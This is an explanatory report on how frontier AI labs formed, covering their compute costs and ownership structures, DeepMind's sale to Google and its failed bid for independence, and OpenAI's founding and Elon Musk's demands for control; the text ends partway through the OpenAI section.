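# How acquisitions and founder disputes produced today's frontier AI labs

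## Today's frontier labs and where each came from

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. As of December 2026, the main Western ones are Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Several Chinese companies are some months behind. The founders of most of these labs set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

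Most of the Western labs are closely connected through their founders, early investors and former employees. *From DeepMind to Colossus* (Buntz, 2026) traces these connections back to 2010, when DeepMind started in London with Musk among its earliest investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year Musk helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. A group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk had left OpenAI's board by then, and in 2023 he founded xAI, which SpaceX has since absorbed. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* counts only three of OpenAI's eleven co-founders as still having active roles at OpenAI in May 2026.

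The rivals also do a lot of business with one another. In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", but in May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

### What a lab needs and what it costs

A lab needs researchers, capital and compute, meaning the computing power to train and run models and the chips and data centres that supply it.

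Compute is the largest expense. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. That is about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion, which implies that spending grew by roughly two-thirds from the first quarter.

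Anthropic has rented nearly all of this capacity, so its own capital spending for the half-year was only $482 million. But Tully counts seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic must pay about 70% of that sum even if it never uses the machines.

OpenAI's costs are of the same order. Its 2025 accounts show $34 billion of costs against $13.07 billion of revenue, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

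Frontier labs now raise far more capital than they did a few years ago. Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in 2021, which would have paid for about two days of the company's compute in the spring of 2026. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its initial public offering in November raised roughly $81 billion more, the most on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its own offering in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Even Google, one of the most profitable businesses in the world, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*).

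Anthropic's filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into its shares. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to what a lab costs. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

Researchers are the hardest input to price. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but labs are competing for a much smaller group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As a rival, he had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and the figure would in any case describe only a few people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes Noam Shazeer leaving Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John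 Jumper leaving Google for Anthropic within the same month. Researchers told Axios that they also care about access to compute and influence over what gets built. A new lab therefore needs money to get compute and compute to get researchers, but investors mostly want to see the researchers first.

### Who controls the labs

The main labs stood as follows in December 2026.

| Lab | Founded | Founders' previous employers | Parent organisation | Present owner or controller |
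|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merged with Google Brain in 2023 | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg: University College London; Mustafa Suleyman: a consultancy he co-founded | Google | Alphabet, Google's parent, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Altman: Y Combinator; Musk: Tesla and SpaceX; Ilya Sutskever: Google; Greg Brockman: Stripe; seven others | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation, which appoints the board |
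| Anthropic | 2021 | All seven: OpenAI | None; on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026 | The seven co-founders, with a trust that has powers over the board |
| SpaceX's AI division | March 2023, as xAI | Musk: Tesla and SpaceX; early engineers: Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | SpaceX, under Musk |
| Meta | 2013, as Facebook AI Research; reorganised in 2025 | Yann LeCun, first head: New York University; Alexandr Wang, head since 2025: Scale AI | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
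| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng: High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded | High-Flyer | Liang |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 2023, first release | Alibaba staff | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin: Recurrent AI, a start-up he co-founded | None | Independent; Alibaba is a large shareholder |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Tsinghua University | None | Independent; on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 |

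In several of these rows, ownership shares don't match control, and the mismatch is greatest at OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Pritchard (2026) reports in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and Microsoft 27%, yet only the Foundation appoints the board. The Foundation's stake, including rights to further shares, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

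Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders hold a special class of shares that, on Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, lets them run the company more or less indefinitely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has its own powers, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Once enough founders leave, the Trust takes charge. Public shareholders therefore bought a claim on the profits but very little say in how the company is run.

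Large technology companies own sizeable stakes in both labs but control neither. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets these stakes as hedges, because the investors have their own AI programmes and want a share of the winner if those fail. He also suspects that they avoid controlling stakes only because these would raise red flags. This is a commentator's inference, but it matters when counting how many labs are independent.

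The SpaceX division has changed its name faster than any other entry in the table. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

### Sales, departures and quarrels

In an acquisition, one company buys another, as Google did with DeepMind. In a hire-and-license deal, known in the industry as a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays to license its technology. This gives the large company much of the benefit of an acquisition, while the start-up continues as a separate company with its remaining staff. Microsoft made such a deal in 2024 with Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up.

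A spin-off here is a new company whose founders left an existing one in the same industry, whether or not the old company agreed. Anthropic is the clearest example. In finance, the word usually refers only to a unit that a parent company deliberately separates from itself. A founder dispute is a conflict among founders or top leaders over control, credit, trust, money or direction. In 2017, for example, Musk pushed for a majority of OpenAI's equity and the right to choose most of its board.

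OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and the dispute produced no new company. SpaceX bought xAI in a merger valued at $1.25 trillion. Musk ran both companies at the time, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid.

### How far to trust the record

Nearly everyone who has explained why the founders fell out had something to gain from the explanation, so the best evidence of the founders' motives is what they wrote privately at the time, before they knew how things would end. Much of that material, including emails among the founders and passages from the private diary of OpenAI's president, Brockman, is public only because Musk sued OpenAI, in a case that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk recruited its co-founder Andrej Karpathy for Tesla. He wrote to a Tesla vice-president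 that the OpenAI people would want to kill him, which shows that he knew how the move would look.

Lawyers on each side searched a large mass of documents and showed the court the lines that helped their case. A sentence from a diary may reflect one bad evening more than a settled view. The passages are better evidence of what their writers knew and wanted on a given date than of what the whole group intended.

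Testimony at this trial was sworn and subject to cross-examination, but the witnesses were mostly parties to the dispute. Musk testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds, and that this exchange helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Brockman testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI partly because it could help him raise $80 billion for a city on Mars. Both accounts favor the witness's own side. Testimony deserves more weight where it hurts the witness, as when Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" trained its Grok model on the output of OpenAI's models, or ranked xAI behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

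Books contain the best scenes but require the most care as sources. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes Musk calling Hassabis for an hour from an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party, trying to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. Isaacson had spent two years at Musk's side. Authors with that kind of access get stories nobody else has, but largely from people who look good in them.

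Founders' explanations of their departures have a similar weakness. When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, he cited a possible future conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI. The conflict was real enough, but he left after a fight over control of OpenAI that the public heard little about for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He may well have thought so when he left OpenAI in 2020, but he said it as the head of a competitor, with customers and recruits listening.

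For dates and terms, the order of trust is nearly the reverse. Securities filings are the best source because a company that misstates a contract in one faces legal liability, while an interviewee does not. Filings can still be interpreted differently. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above Tully's total from the same S-1. Filings are also written to attract investors. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. On that reading, the S-1 is poor evidence of why Anthropic exists, though still good evidence of what it owes.

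Even basic figures are uncertain when no one was required to file them. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public and the Financial Times then verified them, so they are well reported but less authoritative than a filing. R&D World reports that DeepMind's price in 2014 was about $500 million, while other sources put it at $650 million.

### Four explanations for the number of labs

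There are four competing explanations for why there are so many labs. The first is personal conflict, in which founders could not stand or trust one another, so they left to start new labs. The second is disagreement over principle, usually about safety or who should control AGI, which would have driven people apart even if they had got on well. The third is commercial strategy, with companies buying, merging or splitting labs because it was profitable. The fourth is abundant capital. On this view, investors had more money than places to put it, so any credible researcher who left could start a lab, and the quarrels determined little beyond the labs' names and founding dates.

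A single event often has several causes. Musk's 2017 bid for control of OpenAI looks like a clash of personalities in Brockman's account, where Musk stormed around the table and tore a painting off the wall. It was also an argument about who should govern a powerful technology and, if Brockman is right about Mars, a plan to raise money. Researchers who change labs today have similarly mixed motives. A recruiter told Axios that the reasons were partly money and "some ego about changing the world."

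Whatever their reason for leaving, people need capital, compute and the legal freedom to go before they can build a working lab. A disagreement can explain why Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, but not why investors then gave them $124 million. The most informative cases are those where a lab began without a dispute or where a dispute didn't lead to a new lab.

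## DeepMind's sale to Google and its failed attempt to leave

DeepMind is the clearest case of a long dispute that produced no new lab. Its founders sold it to Google in 2014 and soon wanted it out of Google's sole control. They found a backer with a billion dollars and at one point had a draft agreement with Google, but DeepMind never left the company.

The most detailed account is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The Wall Street Journal and the magazine Colossus published excerpts in March 2026. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on his critics, including Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, who later fell out with Hassabis. But both men wanted independence from Google, so on that subject Suleyman's account is less of a check on Hassabis's than their falling-out might suggest. Other reporters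 covered parts of the story in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and their versions differ from Mallaby's in places.

### Why Hassabis stopped raising money

Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a game designer and then a neuroscientist, started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Suleyman and Shane Legg. The investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of its first £2 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk invested $5 million in 2012 as a way to monitor the lab.

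By late 2012 Thiel did not want to invest any more. Mallaby reports that he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Researchers were also becoming more expensive to hire. That winter Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, auctioned himself and two of his students. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, describes the auction as the moment that changed Hassabis's mind. He had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Now he decided he had no choice but to sell.

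Hodson disagrees. He writes that Hassabis "didn't need to sell" because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund the research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, since a company can have enough money to operate but not enough to keep its best people once Google and Facebook start bidding for them. The games plan was also unlikely to work. Hassabis had closed his own game studio in 2005 after several flops, and by 2017 DeepMind was spending £200 million a year on staff alone.

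Hassabis also disliked fundraising, and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, exploited this. Page told him, in effect, that building a company on the scale of Google would take most of a career, but that if Hassabis really wanted to build AGI, he could start at once with the money and computers Google already had.

### Three bidders

Page wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing a demonstration of its software learning to play old Atari games, according to Metz and colleagues. He may have first heard of the lab from Musk, who described it to him in 2012, shortly after investing in it. If so, Musk helped bring about the sale, which he later tried to stop.

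Facebook offered the founders more than Google did. There is little doubt about this, since Fortune lists the higher offer among the subjects of an interview with Hassabis. Why he turned it down is less certain. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to the founders' conditions on how the technology could be used. According to Mallaby, Hassabis talked with Zuckerberg and concluded that Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both explanations flatter Hassabis, but his decision to take the lower offer is better evidence of his motives than either account. After losing DeepMind, Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun to build a lab for Facebook.

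When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money for a rival deal. Musk told Hassabis by phone that Page should not control the future of AI. But he and Nosek were still looking for the money, while Google already had it and could also supply the compute. Isaacson presents Musk's effort as an attempt to stop Google. Musk's own lawsuit against OpenAI, however, described a bid to buy DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*, and a purchase would have put him in charge, or close to it. Mallaby is harsher, and writes that Musk was bitter for a year afterwards because Hassabis had spurned him.

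Musk's bid is often attributed to his quarrel with Page about whether machines should be allowed to replace humans, but sources disagree on whether the quarrel came before the sale. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. Isaacson also describes Musk and Page arguing about AI on many other nights, so Musk could have distrusted Page in 2013 whichever date is right.

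### The price and the conditions

Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Metz and colleagues report a price of $650 million. Hodson gives $600 million and the Times Magazine £400 million, or about $660 million at the exchange rate of the time, so $650 million is probably close. According to the excerpts from Mallaby's book, Google set its price by putting a value on each researcher, since DeepMind had little else to value. The Hinton auction came to nearly $15 million per person, and at that rate $650 million would have paid for 44 people. Thiel and the other early investors made a return of about 5,000%.

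Besides paying the founders, Google promised them that DeepMind would stay in London, that nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it built.

The third promise went further than outsiders knew at the time. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior barristers in London had drawn up. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source told him that all three founders had seats on the board. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's questions about the agreement, and neither company has published the text.

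### The safety board meets once

The board met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt, the chairman, attended from Google. The others there included Musk, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival.

Metz and colleagues give the fullest description of the meeting. DeepMind's founders reported that they were pressing ahead and that the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would turn on Google, and he argued that the company would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it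 destroyed.

The board never met again. Isaacson reports that Musk thought it was "basically" bullshit, but Musk had two reasons to think little of it. He had lost the bidding for DeepMind, and by the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI as a competitor. Hoffman also backed OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt double-crossed because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans in confidence and then used what they heard. That gave him a good reason not to call a second meeting.

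But the board would probably have failed even without OpenAI. The people it was supposed to restrain owned the company and took part in the board's meetings, and they did not accept that there was much to worry about. The board also had nothing to decide, because its legal power covered AGI, which did not exist. It apparently had no say over existing products and research. Google would not tell the press who the members were.

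After the 2014 agreement, Hassabis and Suleyman spent several years looking for a different legal structure. This suggests that they did not want to rely on the agreement, though it may have been as strong on paper as Hodson's source believed.

### The talks on independence

Four days before the meeting at SpaceX, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, which would hold some of Google's businesses as separate companies. DeepMind's founders hoped to separate their company from Google too, and their lawyers and bankers worked on it for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mallaby about his book.

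According to the excerpts in the Wall Street Journal and Colossus, one of DeepMind's proposals was a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, either would need the votes of at least two independents for a simple majority, so the outsiders would decide the matter. This was a much bolder idea than the safety board because the nine members would govern the lab itself and would not have to wait for AGI to arrive.

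Another proposal was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members instead promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Alphabet could have kept a contract with DeepMind and some seats on its board, but without shares it would no longer have owned the company Google bought in 2014.

Hassabis and Suleyman also prepared to leave without Google's consent. They expected a walk-out to cost $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards it despite the bad feeling over OpenAI. Even if they never used the money, being able to leave could get them better terms from Google, so it is hard to tell whether the walk-out was a plan, a threat or both.

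The talks got as far as a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal, under which Google would have paid an independent DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. But Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the Alphabet reorganisation, objected. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) notes that he had called AI the key to Google's future. The deal would have required Google to pay for that technology while giving up control of it. By 2019 the plan had collapsed.

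Earlier reporting supports the outline of this account. In May 2021, five years before Mallaby's book, Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal revealed that DeepMind's founders had wanted the legal structure of a nonprofit because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) recounts her report. Unlike Mallaby, Olson did not depend on Hassabis for a biography.

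In a less heroic account, Metz and colleagues write that the founders tried to break away in 2017, that Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and that everyone then stayed. The raises may well have calmed the staff, but they cannot be the whole explanation for why everyone stayed, because the founders went on negotiating for years afterwards.

Unlike the other accounts, Hodson's March 2019 article does not mention the talks, although they had been going on for years and he spoke to 25 people. He judged that Google had "not interfered much" with DeepMind and thought that the ethics board put Hassabis in a strong position. The people who knew about the talks either weren't among his sources or didn't tell him, and DeepMind's managers had good reason to keep quiet while they were still negotiating. The sums of money in Mallaby's account don't appear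 in Hodson's article or in the one by Metz and colleagues, so they are less well supported than the rest of the story.

### What held the team in place

The founders could not take DeepMind back after selling it, because Google was the only shareholder and controlled its code, patents and trained systems. The 2014 agreement limited what Google could do with the technology on its own, but it did not give the founders the right to take that technology with them. If they had left, they would have had to rebuild years of work from memory and published papers, while Google's lawyers watched for anything that looked copied.

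They also had a financial reason to wait. The founders and early employees had an earn-out, so they would receive their full payment from the sale only if they stayed for an agreed time. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million. The earn-outs were due about five years after the sale, but a source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' dates back by two years. Hodson doubted that Hassabis cared much about the money for its own sake, but other staff, who were also needed for a walk-out, may have cared more.

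Google's leverage had limits. Many DeepMind employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to the parent company, and Google would rather keep them in London than lose them to Facebook or Apple. This is probably why it negotiated for so long instead of refusing.

The largest obstacle was the cost of running the lab. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and nearly all of its income was the £54 million it billed to other Alphabet companies. By 2019 the annual loss was £477 million, or about $660 million. At that rate Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted eighteen months. The full $5 billion would have lasted seven or eight years if the losses had stopped growing, but only four or five if they had kept growing at the pace of 2017 to 2019. The founders would then have had to raise more money or start selling something, both of which they had joined Google to avoid.

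The $15 billion in the term sheet would have solved this problem, since it came to more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss every year for ten years. But the money would have come from Google, and the founders could not comfortably afford independence without it, so Pichai could veto the plan.

### Suleyman's removal and the end of the talks

Meanwhile, Google was taking over parts of DeepMind. Suleyman had built a health division whose main product, Streams, warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google's products. In November 2018 Google announced that its new health unit would absorb the division, and DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said everyone had agreed to the change and that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent. Hodson reports that the health staff were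 angry and that several planned to leave.

In August 2019 DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave, Bloomberg reported. Staff had complained about how he managed people, and he later apologised for driving them too hard. That December he announced he was moving to a policy job at Google, which he later left to found Inflection.

The complaints against Suleyman are enough to explain his removal, without assuming that Google was taking revenge for the talks. His departure weakened the case for independence. He had been the keenest of DeepMind's leaders on an ethics and safety board, according to Mallaby, and he had helped Hassabis recruit Hoffman. Hassabis had to continue without him, and by this time the two were estranged.

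*Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* (2021), a Wall Street Journal podcast with Olson, reports that some form of negotiation continued until Google ended it in April 2021. Google's stated reason was that independence made no sense after all the money it had put in. In Mallaby's account, the talks collapsed two years earlier, in 2019. Most likely, the large deal fell through then and the two sides kept discussing smaller changes.

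The promise of independent oversight ended at the same time. The Verge reported that, from then on, a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind said publicly only that it had "explored different structures" over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

### The merger with Google Brain

That autonomy lasted two more years. Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had led in California since before Google bought DeepMind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two labs with separate leaders became hard to justify. On 20 April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, under Hassabis.

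In a note to staff about the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, Hassabis wrote that the work needed "greater speed" and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger more bluntly, as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Hassabis privately told Mallaby that spring that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

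The merger gave Hassabis more power than he had ever had. He now ran nearly all of Google's advanced AI research, including the work of his former internal rivals, and that research went straight into products that billions of people used. But the merger also made separation nearly impossible, because after 2023 a departing DeepMind would have taken Google's main AI models with it.

The conditions of the 2014 sale have weakened since then. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so little seems to remain of the promise that nobody would use DeepMind's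 technology for military purposes. Google may argue that the promise covered only the original company's technology.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, now runs the lab as a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters. Google denied this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis may have minded the change less than his staff did. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a Semafor report that he had handed over daily operations about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling.

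### A spin-off that did not happen

DeepMind's founders disagreed with Google about who should control AGI, and they spent years trying to gain independence, with a great deal of legal work. DeepMind is still part of Google, which shows that disagreement over principle is not enough to create an independent lab.

DeepMind's founders were probably sincere in their disagreement with Google, but they did not feel strongly enough to accept a much smaller lab. They could have resigned, given up some of their stock and started again with whoever followed them, as Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI and raised $124 million. Hoffman alone had pledged DeepMind's founders eight times as much. But they wanted to take the whole lab with them, preferably with Google's blessing, which made leaving much harder. They also had more to lose than Anthropic's founders did: a large research budget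 with few commercial demands on it and, in Hassabis's case, a science programme that later won him a Nobel Prize.

The case also suggests that plentiful capital does not always produce more labs. Money can help people leave, but a rich parent company can also use it to keep them. Google raised salaries in 2017 and continued to cover losses that would have frightened most investors at the time. Hoffman's pledge was very large for 2017, but it was only a fifth of what the founders thought they needed.

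Google does not object to every departure. When it changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, Dean and several colleagues left to start a company that Google will invest in and sell computing to, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Unlike Hassabis and Suleyman, who had asked to take the whole lab, Dean's group took only a few people.

If the talks had succeeded, there would probably be one more frontier lab, because Google would have kept Brain and built on it, but it is much less certain that DeepMind could have stayed independent. Axios suggests that Google's ownership, which Hassabis could not escape, may have become his biggest advantage, since Google funds his lab from its own profits while OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money. Google would have paid $15 billion over ten years, which is roughly ten months of Anthropic's spending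 on compute and infrastructure at its early 2026 rate. An independent DeepMind would have run short of money long before the ten years were up and had to turn to one of the few companies with enough chips and cash to support it, of which Google would have been an obvious candidate.

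## The founding of OpenAI and Elon Musk's departure

OpenAI began with Sam Altman's worry that Google would be the first to build AGI. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about fifty of the field's best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Tech Emails, an online archive of court documents, lists Altman's message among the exhibits from the 2026 trial.

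Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In July the two men had dinner with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others to discuss whether a new lab could catch up with DeepMind and keep up with it. Altman and Brockman started recruiting immediately afterwards, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk.

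### What Musk knew before the safety board met

*Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes his charge that Musk and Hoffman used what they heard at DeepMind's safety board meeting of 14 August 2015 "to double-cross" Hassabis. If this means that OpenAI grew out of the meeting, it is wrong, because Altman's first written proposal came nearly twelve weeks earlier and Musk had agreed to the outline in June. OpenAI's lawyers date one phrase from the June email to May, but both months came before the meeting.

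Musk was already helping to plan a competitor when DeepMind's founders described their work to him in confidence, so the dates do not rule out bad faith. If he did not tell them about the plan, Hassabis had better reason to be angry than Mallaby suggests.

What Musk heard at DeepMind's presentation may also have made him keener on OpenAI. He asked for a larger role only that autumn, after meeting the people Altman and Brockman hoped to hire. The emails from those months that were public by the end of 2024 are about pay, publicity and legal structure, and none mentions the presentation. But this is weak evidence against its influence, because few people would put such a thing in writing.

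Altman proposed OpenAI in writing sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Fortune traces the lab to the purchase itself, which it says scared Musk into launching a rival. Musk was certainly scared, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complaining of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### A nonprofit with a billion-dollar pledge

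Musk doubted the nonprofit form from the start, telling Altman in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The others thought a nonprofit would do for the time being, and OpenAI launched as one on 11 December, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

The nonprofit form helped OpenAI recruit even though Google could outbid it. OpenAI first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Google was paying one researcher OpenAI wanted $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the next day. Altman told Musk that the team felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

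The founders' promise of openness was looser than OpenAI's name implied. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

Musk's largest contribution was supposed to be money. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

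By those totals, Musk was a minority donor, but in late 2017 he complained to the other founders that he was providing 70% of the cash. Both figures can be right if other donors gave later or gave things other than cash. OpenAI depended on him at least during the 2017 negotiations.

### Why the founders wanted billions

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why compute had become so important. A large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments, but not larger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of processors to run a single experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

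A month later he said that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. The first step would cost at most $12 million for hardware and another $5–6 million to run it for a year. But spending would then have to grow exponentially, and Sutskever guessed that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in six months.

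Donations were unlikely to pay for this. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was confident of only tens of millions.

All of them, including Musk, therefore began considering a company that could take investment. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk sent the others an article on China's plans to lead in AI and said it might be another reason "to change course". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

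OpenAI (2024) published many of these messages under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The messages strongly support that claim, but they are less clear about what kind of for-profit he wanted and what he thought would happen to the nonprofit.

### The terms Musk asked for

Zilis wrote to Musk about the other founders' worries on 28 August 2017. Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give him near-full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one non-negotiable condition was an "ironclad" guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

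Musk kept negotiating anyway. On 4 September Zilis and Brockman discussed his equity, and one of them wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. New investors and independents would bring the total to twelve or sixteen. At sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

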